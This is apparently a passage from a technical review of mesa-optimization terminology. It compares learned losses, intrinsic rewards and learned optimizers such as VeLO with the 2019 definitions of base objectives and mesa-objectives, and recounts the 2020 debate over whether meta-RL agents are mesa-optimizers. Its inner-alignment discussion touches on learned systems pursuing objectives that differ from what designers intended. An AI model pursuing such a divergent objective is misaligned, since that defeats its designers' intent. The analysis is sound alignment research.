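The outer-loop reading is useful for describing what the outer loop got wrong. For example, Hubinger and colleagues call a system suboptimality aligned if its objective is wrong but some limitation in its search makes it behave well in training. They describe a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Similarly, the one-parameter loss with its minimum at 2.05 brings the policy to the right place only because training stops after three steps.

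The remaining option is to drop the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective" and number the levels. The policy is level 0 with objective $G$, the inner loop is level 1 with $L_\phi$, and the outer loop is level 2 with $J$. Numbers work for any stack of loops, but they don't show who wrote an objective.

| Base optimizer | Base objective | Learned algorithm | What the learned loss is | Useful for |
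|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | $L_\phi$ | The policy | The base objective | Asking what shaped a policy |
| Outer loop | $J$ | The inner learner | The inner learner's mesa-objective | Asking what the outer loop selected, and whether it will transfer |
| Not named | Not named | Not named | The level 1 objective | Describing three or more loops |

The 2019 definitions allow either reading. For AI services that build other services, Hubinger and colleagues allow the base optimizer to be either the next-to-last service in the chain or the entire chain above the final one. If both loops together counted as one base optimizer, the learned loss would be only a component of it. A writer can adopt either reading but should avoid switching partway through an argument, because "the base objective" would then refer to $L_\phi$ in one sentence and $J$ in the next.

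### The precedent of the trained reward model

In discussing earlier work on reward modeling, Hubinger and colleagues class one kind of learned training signal, the reward model, as a base objective. A reward model is a network trained on people's ratings or comparisons of samples to predict how they would judge a piece of behavior. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well with the network. Hubinger and colleagues also write that practitioners control the base objective either by specifying the loss directly or by "training a model for it".

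A base objective can therefore be something no programmer wrote, which removes the main reason not to call a learned loss a base objective. But a learned loss is only partly comparable to a reward model, because the two are trained on different evidence.

A reward model for the mazes might give 0.8 to a route ending at a red lamp. If a person has rated such a route 0, training on that rating lowers the model's prediction. The learned loss also gives the lamp 0.8, but meta-training never compares that number with a person's judgment of lamps. The outer loop changes it only if policies trained on it do badly on $J$. The outer loop can even make a loss less accurate if that improves the trained policy. In the one-parameter example, a loss that began as an exact copy of $J$ moved away from it because the copy trained the policy too slowly.

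Hubinger and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast when they discuss hard-coded optimization. They argue that if training rewards a component for predicting the base reward, selection favors good predictions even where a bad prediction would have led to a good policy. With a learned loss, selection favors the bad prediction in that situation.

So a reward model can be called a base objective both because it trains the policy and because it estimates what people want. Only the first reason applies to a learned loss. People also have "direct control" over a learned loss only in a weaker sense. They can correct a reward model by adding judgments about the cases it gets wrong, but to correct a learned loss without editing it by hand, they have to change $J$, the training tasks or the length of the inner run, and then see what the outer loop produces.

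The contrast is not absolute, because a reward model is also unreliable outside its training data. One trained only on red doors couldn't separate "door" from "red" either. An engineer who trains five reward models and keeps the one that produces the best policy has also added a small outer loop, which selects the reward model partly for the policy it trains.

### The optimal reward problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning had separate words for $J$ and $L_\phi$ ten years before the 2019 paper. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from a learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it:

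$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

Here $h_{r,E}$ is the agent's history as it learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and $F$ is the fitness function. Fitness corresponds to $J$, with higher scores better, and the reward corresponds to the negative of the learned loss. A learned reward is in effect a learned loss for which people wrote the rule that turns rewards into parameter updates.

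In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The outer loop was simply an exhaustive search. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

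| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row, which penalized thirst, mattered most. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a penalty, even though water earned no fitness. Fitness peaked when the reward for being thirsty was 0.04 lower than for not being thirsty, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

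Hubinger and colleagues give a similar account of why a mesa-objective might consist of proxies. A base optimizer can save the learned algorithm some computation by finding useful proxies in advance. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Likewise, the thirst penalty means the Q-learner doesn't have to learn from fitness alone that drinking now makes many later meals possible.

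Both papers draw on evolution, but Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 analogy has two levels, while Singh and colleagues' earlier account has three. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from genetic fitness, though they offer this as an evocative analogy, not a careful argument. Singh and colleagues divide the brain's part into an innate reward and learning during a lifetime. Evolution supplies the reward, which captures what is true across environments, such as the usefulness of water. Learning then captures local facts, such as where the water is. On this division, the innate reward is in the position of a learned loss, between evolution's criterion and whatever the individual comes to want.

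### The designer's reward and the agent's

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned the idea into advice for engineers. They distinguish the designer's objective reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the agent's internal reward, which is a parameter of the agent, like its learning rate. Designers usually use one function for both, which the paper calls confounding the two sets of goals. Another 2010 paper, cited in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), calls this the "preferences–parameters confound" in its title. A single reward function then has to both express preferences and make a limited agent behave well, and the best function for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

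Their experiments used a simulated bird that hunted worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. In one version, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It learned a model of its surroundings and used it to plan, but the model did not record which corridors the bird had already checked. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The internal reward could also include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

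| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. With the best internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps. That reward weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989. A reader who took those weights as the designer's preferences would conclude that the designer cared mostly about variety.

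Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a separate internal reward helps only because agents are limited, and that an agent without limits should get the designer's reward. Another experiment supported this, using a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths, the best internal reward was sometimes worth at least two extra steps. At a depth of eight, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, it no longer helped. Likewise, the minimum of the one-parameter loss approaches the minimum of $J$ as the number of training steps grows.

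Later work kept the separation between designer and agent but did not always treat it as helpful. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) credits this distinction to Singh and colleagues, among others, and says that the designer and agent are commonly different parties in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also has a designer's reward and a proxy reward that the agent optimizes, but there the two differ because the designer's preferences are hard to specify exactly. The gap is an error in that model, whereas in the foraging experiments it was the reason the agent succeeded. A gap between $J$ and $L_\phi$ can be an error or a help, so its existence alone is not evidence of a problem.

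This older vocabulary calls the internal reward the agent's goal, which is accurate only for some agents. The foraging bird consulted its internal reward every time it planned a move, so it did use the reward to choose among actions. On the outer-loop reading, this is hard-coded optimization, and the internal reward is a mesa-objective in a fairly strict sense. Unlike a learned loss, it belongs in the bottom right cell of the earlier table.

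A follow-up by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradient ascent on the designer's return. It treats the weights of the reward function as the parameters of the policy, because a fixed planner converts the reward function into behavior. These weights are the only parameters the method learns. If the planner looks zero steps ahead, it scores each action by the reward function alone, and the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient. There is then no search left, and one could equally well call the learned numbers a reward or a table of action preferences.

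### Rewards that only train the policy

In most current systems, the policy is a network that chooses actions without evaluating any reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the optimal reward framework to such policies. They call the designer's reward extrinsic and the learned one intrinsic. In each round, a gradient step on a weighted sum of the two rewards updates the policy. A meta-gradient step then updates the intrinsic reward to raise the updated policy's extrinsic return. Zheng et al. write that intrinsic rewards "serve only to influence the change in policy parameters", which is a good description of a base objective on the inner-loop reading.

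Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Agents with the learned reward scored higher than agents with the game score alone on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine, measured on a scale normalized to human scores. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because the researchers searched over two extra settings for each game and reported the best results, while the comparison agents kept their default settings.

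In a second experiment, five simulated robots learned to move, with the extrinsic reward arriving only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward helped four of them and hurt the four-legged "ant". Zheng and colleagues then removed the extrinsic reward from the policy's training, so that it reached the policy only through the learned reward. Compared with training on both rewards, the results were similar on three robots, worse on one and better on another. In those runs, the outer loop had produced the entire criterion that selected the policy. If a base objective had to be something that people wrote, these policies would have had none, even though gradient descent was optimizing them in the usual way.

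In that method, the learned reward adapts to one agent on one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead trained a reward across many lifetimes, each of which began with a new random policy. The reward was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory, and its input was everything that had happened in the agent's lifetime so far. The meta-objective was the total extrinsic reward over the lifetime. Backpropagating through thousands of policy updates was not feasible, so they computed the meta-gradient over only a few updates and used a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

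In one of their grid worlds, the agent could visit objects A, B and C, whose values were drawn at random and stayed fixed for a lifetime. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. When A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit one of them in the first episode and the other in the second. From the third episode on, it encouraged A, because the agent's history now revealed what the objects were worth. Rewards trained to maximize the return of a single episode did worse in this world, because testing an unknown object may bring a negative reward in that episode.

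In another world, A and C swapped values, 1 and −1, every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behavior that still earned the most extrinsic reward. This made the policy less committed to that behavior, and the agent recovered faster after the swap than agents trained on the extrinsic reward. The learned reward briefly conflicted with the designer's extrinsic reward because this raised the total extrinsic reward over the agent's lifetime.

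These experiments give some support to both readings. Zheng and colleagues note that one can regard their system as a special case of RL², a method that trains one large recurrent network to do its own learning within a lifetime. On this view, the policy, its gradient updates and the reward are all parts of a single learned algorithm that the outer loop optimizes, as in the outer-loop reading. But the reward also worked outside that system. It could train agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, agents with four additional diagonal moves, and even agents that used Q-learning, though it was learned with agents that used a different algorithm. RL² did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, but its policies did poorly with reversed controls. An objective that people can move from one learner to another is easier to think of as a base objective than one encoded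 in a network's weights.

### Does the agent own the objective?

"Mesa-objective" can suggest a goal that belongs to the system itself. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) argues that learned losses are not the agent's own in this sense. He distinguishes signals that are defined independently of the agent's features, and so could be applied uniformly to any agent, from signals that depend on the agent's internal state. A subjective function is a higher-order objective that depends on this internal state, and an agent can use it to choose its own goals. Methods that learn a loss almost always tie it to an external measure of task performance. Gershman notes that without this tie, the loss could become vacuous, for example by awarding the maximum reward to every output. He concludes that these methods "do not learn truly subjective loss functions".

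His own proposal is that an agent should choose goals by expected prediction error, the amount by which it will do better than it currently predicts:

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

$V_g(s)$ is the return the agent will actually get from state $s$ when it pursues goal $g$, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its estimate of that return. Once the agent has mastered a goal and predicts its return correctly, $U_g$ falls to zero and the agent moves on to something else. The agent can't keep $U_g$ above zero by declaring everything rewarding, because its estimates soon match the actual returns. Two agents in the same situation can have different objectives because they expect different returns. Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

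The argument is right that a learned loss is tied to an external score, but that doesn't settle whether the loss is a base objective or a mesa-objective. A base optimizer selects every mesa-objective through its effect on an external score, so the tie doesn't rule out a mesa-objective. The base/mesa distinction also differs from Gershman's, because a mesa-objective need not be subjective in his sense. For example, an agent that searches for red things has a mesa-objective, but anyone could score any other agent by the same rule.

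His point does help when we ask how long $J$ keeps correcting a learned loss. In the 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues, the extrinsic return corrects the learned reward for as long as the policy trains. ML3 and *Evolved Policy Gradients* freeze the loss after meta-training, so $J$ can no longer correct it, even if policies trained with it get worse.

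## Is a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer?

A learned optimizer is not a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 usage, although it nearly meets the short definition. It is a trained function that turns gradients and stored state into parameter updates. It replaces gradient descent's update rule, whereas a learned loss replaces only the function that gradient descent minimizes. An outer loop finds it, much as a base optimizer finds a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues still distinguish the two, because optimizing is the task a learned optimizer was trained for. That reason applies well to a network that trains image classifiers, but less well to agents that learn while they act. In 2020, those agents prompted a dispute about what evidence could show that a network is a mesa-optimizer.

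### From a recurrent network to VeLO

Many hand-written optimizers keep some memory of past gradients. Momentum, one of the simplest, keeps a running total $h$:

$$h_{k+1} = 0.9\,h_k + \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha h_{k+1}$$

With the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, $\theta$ starting at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, momentum and plain gradient descent both move $\theta$ to 0.6 on the first step. On the second step, gradient descent reaches 1.08 and momentum reaches 1.62, because momentum also adds 0.9 times the previous step. A person chose the form of this rule and the number 0.9.

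Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a small recurrent network $m_\phi$ in place of the formula:

$$(g_k,\; h_{k+1}) = m_\phi\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k),\; h_k\big), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + g_k$$

At each step, the program computes the gradient of the model's loss and then runs the network $m_\phi$ once for each of the model's parameters. The network takes that parameter's gradient and memory and returns an update and a new memory. It uses the same weights $\phi$ for every parameter but keeps a separate memory for each, so a network with two layers of 20 units can train models with tens of thousands of parameters.

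The outer loop improved $\phi$ by having the network train a model for 20 steps at a time and backpropagating through those steps. The meta-objective $J$ was the sum of the model's losses at each step. Andrychowicz and colleagues cared mainly about the final loss, but a $J$ that counted only the last step would have made this kind of training inefficient. They also ignored the effect of $\phi$ on later gradients, which removed the second derivatives from the calculation.

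The learned optimizer trained a small digit classifier faster than the standard optimizer Adam and other hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates. It was still faster when the classifier had twice as many hidden units, or two hidden layers instead of one. It no longer worked when the classifier used a ReLU activation function instead of a sigmoid.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to overcome such failures with scale. Their optimizer runs a recurrent network with 512 units on each block of the model's weights. This network takes in summaries of the weights and gradients, the current training loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the update for each parameter in the block. Running the larger network once per block instead of once per parameter reduces computation,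 since a model has far fewer blocks than parameters.

Meta-training VeLO took about four thousand TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and used a wide variety of generated tasks. Metz and colleagues completed every inner training run and estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies, the method used in *Evolved Policy Gradients*. On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO without any tuning trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times faster on about half. It fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs of around 200,000 steps or more.

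Work from 2026 has passed the size limit with a small fraction of the compute. *Celo2* (2026) describes an optimizer that was meta-trained in 4.5 GPU-hours and then used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks. On that model, it did better than VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was meta-trained on runs of only 160 steps, but it worked on runs of 100,000 steps on language tasks that were not part of its meta-training.

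Learned optimizers still don't always outperform hand-designed ones. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes optimizers that were meta-trained on four simple image tasks and learned from a hand-designed optimizer as an expert. These optimizers transferred to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, but in one comparison the hand-designed optimizer Muon reached the lowest validation loss.

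### The loss it receives and the loss it serves

A learned optimizer receives gradients of the training loss, but the outer loop selects it by $J$, which may be something else.

| Optimizer | Main inputs | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2016 | Gradients of the training loss | Sum of the training losses along the run |
| Metz and colleagues, 2020 | Gradients, parameter values, training and validation loss | Average loss on held-out data along the run |
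| VeLO, 2022 | Gradients, parameter values, training loss, fraction of the run completed | Training loss at the last step |

Even the choice in the bottom row makes a difference. Metz and colleagues found that scoring only the last step led to lower final losses than scoring the average. Scoring only the last step also means $J$ doesn't reward progress along the way. VeLO sometimes lets the loss level off or even rise in the middle of a run, then drop steeply just before the end.

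For this to work, the user has to give VeLO the total number of steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat. When Metz and colleagues let VeLO run past that number, the loss tended to rise slowly, and restarting it on a partly trained model often caused a large spike in the loss. These failures are of the same general kind as a learned loss having its minimum in the wrong place. The outer loop selected for the state of the model at one moment in a run that started from random weights.

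The larger difference is between selecting an optimizer on training data and selecting it on held-out data. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) calls these options "train-by-train" and "train-by-validation". *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) describes train-by-train as the convention in the field, though it also tries the alternative. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer selected on training loss lowered the training loss faster than hand-written rules but did poorly on test data. An optimizer selected on validation loss was also fast and reached a lower test loss.

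A model can reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples, which does not help on held-out data. Selecting optimizers by validation loss therefore favors those that steer models away from memorizing, even if this leaves the training loss unchanged or raises it a little.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, found such a habit in an optimizer selected on held-out data. They gave it a loss with only two parameters:

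$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2$$

The loss is zero at every point with $x = y$, so it doesn't favor any of these points over the others. The gradient is $(x-y,\; y-x)$, so gradient descent changes $x$ and $y$ by equal and opposite amounts and keeps their sum constant. From (3, 1) it goes to (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal, and stops. The learned optimizer also went to the diagonal, but it drifted toward (0, 0).

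A hand-written rule can imitate this by adding a small pull toward zero, so that each step is $-\alpha\,(\nabla f + \lambda\,(x, y))$. The sum $x + y$ then shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha\lambda$ per step. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, a sum of 4 falls to about 1.5 after 100 steps and to 0.03 after 500. Engineers often add such a penalty on large weights because it tends to help models generalize, but nobody added one here. The gradient is zero at (2, 2), so it can't be what keeps the parameters moving, but the optimizer's inputs also include the parameters' own values. Selection on held-out data had built a bias toward small weights into the update rule, and the rule applied that bias to a problem with no held-out data.

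So this optimizer does not simply minimize the loss it is given. Its designers wanted automatic regularization, so the departure was welcome, but they learned what form it took only by running experiments on the finished optimizer.

### The ruling of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) cite the optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues as an example of meta-optimization. They grant that the model found this way is "a kind of learned optimizer", but say it is not the kind they study. In meta-optimization the task is optimization, whereas mesa-optimization can occur with any task, and the model optimizes because doing so helps it perform that task.

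A route planner that appears inside a maze agent is a mesa-optimizer, because the agent was rewarded for reaching the door and planning was a means to that end. VeLO is not a mesa-optimizer, because it was trained to optimize.

The paper's glossary omits this condition and defines a mesa-optimizer only as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer. VeLO could reasonably count as one under that definition, since it is a learned algorithm that trains a model by searching through parameters much as gradient descent does, although it is debatable whether it has an objective of its own. The paper also cites the 2016 optimizer as evidence for mesa-optimization, in a footnote that uses it and RL² to show that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, so a planning agent might learn its planner too.

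Under the same ruling, an outer loop that searches for a better loss is a meta-optimizer, because it is searching for a better way to optimize. In strict 2019 usage, its product is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, and the learned loss is not a mesa-objective. The outer-loop reading extends these terms when it treats the loss as the inner learner's mesa-objective.

### Agents that learn while they act

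According to Hubinger and colleagues, the two papers that come closest to producing mesa-optimizers are RL² (Duan et al., 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang et al., 2016). Both train a recurrent network on a family of tasks with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step the network receives its latest observation, its previous action and the reward for that action. In RL² the network's memory carries over between episodes while the task stays the same, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward across those episodes.

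After training, the weights are frozen. Given a new task from the family, the network starts with no information about that specific task and improves with experience. Since the weights no longer change, whatever it learns must be in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Wang and colleagues argued from this that the network had acquired its own learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it.

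A toy model in the 2019 paper suggests why training might build one learner inside another. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ versions, each needing a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of "optimization power", roughly its amount of training. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on giving the learned algorithm the ability to do $x$ bits of optimization itself, and it spreads the rest over the $N$ versions. The best split is

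$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The best $x$ is where $f'(x) = N$, unless $P$ runs out first: one more bit of ability is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training. The learned algorithm can use its ability on any version, while direct tuning helps with only one. RL² draws a new task for every trial, so its $N$ is very large. The model assumes that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$ and that the versions have nothing in common. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of its assumptions are questionable.

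### Where to draw the line

There are several candidates for what separates VeLO from a mesa-optimizer, and RL² is a good test of them.

| System | Is optimization the task? | Did the designers intend it? | Where does the learning happen? | Treatment in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO and its predecessors | Yes | Yes | In another model's weights | Not the paper's subject |
| RL² and Wang and colleagues | Not on its face: the score is reward | Yes | In activations | Closest existing work to mesa-optimizers |
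| A planner that emerges in a maze agent | No | No | Nowhere: it plans, in activations, but need not learn | Mesa-optimizer |

Classifying these systems by whether their designers intended to produce an optimizer groups them wrongly. Duan and colleagues set out to get a learning algorithm inside the network, just as VeLO's designers set out to get an optimizer, so this test would put RL² with VeLO and leave only the accidental planner as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues treat unintended optimization as a danger that mesa-optimization can bring, but they don't make it part of the definition, and they write of meta-learning research that deliberately tries to use mesa-optimization.

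Sorting systems by where they learn groups them correctly, but for a weak reason. VeLO's weights are also frozen in use, and it also carries a memory from step to step. We can treat the model's parameters and the optimizer's memory as a single state, $s_k = (\theta_k, h_k)$. A learned optimizer is then a recurrent network with fixed weights $\phi$ that turns $s_k$ into $s_{k+1}$, and everything it learns is in its state, as with RL². Whether a number counts as a "weight" or an "activation" depends on how the program labels it. Some networks do something like gradient descent on examples in their input, entirely in activations.

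That leaves the paper's own test, whether optimization is the task. It correctly classifies VeLO and the maze planner, as well as RL² when the task is to find a target in a maze more quickly on later tries. Training on that task rewards reaching the target, and learning the layout is a means to that.

RL² was also trained on bandit problems, where the test gives a much less certain answer. A bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payoffs, and the agent tries to earn as much as it can from a limited number of pulls. To do that it has to find the best arm, which amounts to maximizing an unknown function. The meta-objectives are nearly the same as well:

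$$\text{learned optimizer: minimize } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f(\theta_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{bandit agent: maximize } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

A learned optimizer picks the next parameters to try, and a bandit agent picks the next arm. The optimizer gets a gradient as feedback and the agent gets only a reward, but this difference in information doesn't make their tasks different. The task test therefore makes bandit agents borderline, though it separates the clear cases and is the best of the three tests.

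The 2019 paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure. If the label "mesa-optimizer" also depends on whether optimization was the training task, two identical networks could get different labels because one was trained to optimize and the other came to optimize while being trained for something else. Someone who wants to predict what a network will do in a new situation should care about the structure the two networks share.

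### The dispute of 2020

A later paper by Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in the same way as these recurrent agents, with the dopamine system acting as the outer algorithm. In 2020, Adam Scholl brought this work to the attention of AI safety researchers. A learning algorithm had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network it was training. Scholl read this as mesa-optimization, and as a sign that it might be common in future systems. His argument attracted wide interest, and Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, at first took it as significant evidence that existing systems already contain mesa-optimizers.

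Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. In a bandit problem, the agent can't see which arm is best, so the best policy has to depend on the rewards it has received so far. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it should find one that adapts to its history, and learning that it did shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Shah didn't mind calling the result a learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as new evidence about search inside networks, because the experiments recorded only the policy's behavior and not the process that produced it.

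A very small bandit shows the force of this. Let there be two arms and two pulls, with each arm's chance of paying 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first pull earns 0.5 on average. After a win, the expected payoff of the same arm rises to 2/3. After a loss it falls to 1/3, and the untried arm, still at 1/2, is better. The best policy is therefore to stay after a win and switch after a loss, and its second pull earns

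$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.58$$

An agent with frozen weights thus improves with experience using only a single "if" statement. Another agent could compute the expected payoff of each arm and choose the arm with the larger one. This is a tiny search with an explicit objective, but it leads to exactly the same choices, so no one could tell the two agents apart from a record of their pulls.

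Scholl replied that Wang and colleagues knew machine learning well and had still presented the result as a discovery. Scholl also cited an experiment that tested whether the inner procedure merely repeats actions that had been rewarded or uses a model of the environment to look ahead. The results suggested that it looks ahead. Finally, Scholl found it hard to imagine how an agent could escape unfamiliar mazes quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called searching.

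The maze is the better example because the rule "stay after a win" cannot solve a maze. But the experiment on looking ahead again tested behavior, and a policy can make the same choices as a planner if training has already fixed what to do for each relevant summary of the past. Shah added that if "search" is defined loosely enough to cover all such cases, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and we learn nothing from observing another one.

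Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was neither new nor evidence about the internal structure of models, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimization. This is compatible with the 2019 paper, which had singled out the same line of research. That paper reported what the researchers claimed about their networks and called the work the closest available, which doesn't imply much if nobody has examined the networks' internals. Demski also revised the original assessment and came to regard the result as only a small amount of evidence, though thinking the matter through still left Demski more worried about inner alignment than before.

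### Search, control and learning

Part of the disagreement was about how much the word "mesa-optimizer" should cover. Demski's *Selection vs Control* had already observed that the 2019 definition covers only selection, one of two things people call optimization. Selection compares candidates and keeps the best, while control acts on the world directly and corrects as it goes, as a thermostat does. Demski applied this distinction to trained models during the 2020 discussion and later restated it in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to pursue an objective. A mesa-controller is any model that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by search, thermostat-like rules or memorized moves. Mesa-learning is a separate category, in which a system learns to learn although its designers only wanted it to learn.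 It may or may not involve search.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern saw nothing puzzling about a learner inside a learner. Gwern argued that narrow algorithms are more efficient than general ones on the problems they suit, and that meta-learning works because the inner algorithm can be narrower than the outer one. Gwern's example was an OpenAI network that turned a cube in a robot hand. An outer algorithm had trained the network on many simulated hands, and it adapted to a new hand, probably orders of magnitude faster than retraining could. The network would be useless for playing a video game, though the outer algorithm could learn that too. Shah observed that AI safety researchers seemed to reserve the term "mesa-optimization" for general learning algorithms, especially ones that use search, and had never understood why.

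Demski came to share Shah's doubts about requiring search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search, through heuristic search and methods such as Newton's, which approach a solution in repeated steps, to calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and a searcher and a controller are equally dangerous if they are equally effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

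The broader term, however, may not exclude much. Richard Ngo pointed out that almost any highly competent policy would qualify as a mesa-controller. Demski responded by proposing to leave out systems that are entirely short-sighted, such as a program that answers each question without regard to what happens next, but did not settle on a definition of short-sighted. Demski also notes that a system that does not explicitly represent a goal may misbehave in one situation, but has little reason to misbehave in the same direction in others. That makes the 2019 definition's requirement of an explicit goal a better candidate for keeping than its requirement of search.

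VeLO is hard to place on either side of Demski's distinction between selection and control. At each step it computes a single update from its inputs and applies it without comparing alternatives, which is control. Over a whole run, however, it searches through parameters in the same sense that gradient descent does, and the 2019 paper counts gradient descent as an optimizer. A definition that requires comparing candidates could therefore exclude gradient descent as well as VeLO.

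### Looking at the internal states

Shah objected that behavior is almost no evidence about mechanism, so the natural next step was to examine the mechanism. During the 2020 discussion, one participant suggested that the agents might be using a crude rule, such as usually picking whatever had done best in the last ten steps. Gwern answered that, according to researchers in this area, the network's activations track the problem's "sufficient statistics", the few numbers that contain everything useful about the past. In a two-armed bandit with fixed chances of winning, these are the wins and losses on each arm. The best next move depends only on these counts, and after 100 pulls there are only 176,851 possible sets of them, compared with $4^{100}$ possible histories.

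Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, and colleagues (2020) tested this idea by training recurrent networks on families of prediction and bandit problems simple enough to have a known Bayes-optimal solution. A Bayes-optimal agent starts from the true distribution of tasks, updates its beliefs correctly after each observation and acts as well as those beliefs allow. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like such agents.

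The researchers then compared the agents' internal states. They fitted a map from one kind of agent's states to the other's, and checked whether the mapped states evolved and produced outputs correctly. After training, one agent could approximately simulate the other, so the two were similar in computational structure as well as behavior. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* relies on this result, among others, in proposing meta-learning as a way to construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms for use in psychology.

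This is the kind of evidence the dispute lacked, and it counts against the crude rule. The networks had learned to keep the right records and update them properly, which is a good case of mesa-learning if anything is. The evidence for mesa-search is much weaker. A Bayes-optimal bandit player can choose an arm without searching if something has already worked out which arm to choose for each set of counts. In these experiments, the outer loop could have done that during training and left the network with only the results. The map between states shows that the network's memory contains the same information as the Bayesian agent's. It does not show whether the network weighs the options against an explicit objective when it chooses an action, as the 2019 definition requires.

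## Does a learned update rule have an objective at all?

A learned update rule does not necessarily have an objective. A learned loss is a function that the inner loop descends, and a learned optimizer still uses the gradients of a loss that someone chose. But an outer loop can also learn the entire rule that turns a model's experience into changes to its parameters, and that rule need not descend any fixed function. A test from calculus shows whether a rule is gradient descent on some function. Some standard hand-written rules in reinforcement learning fail this test, and the design of the strongest machine-discovered rules does not ensure that they pass it.

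### The symmetry test

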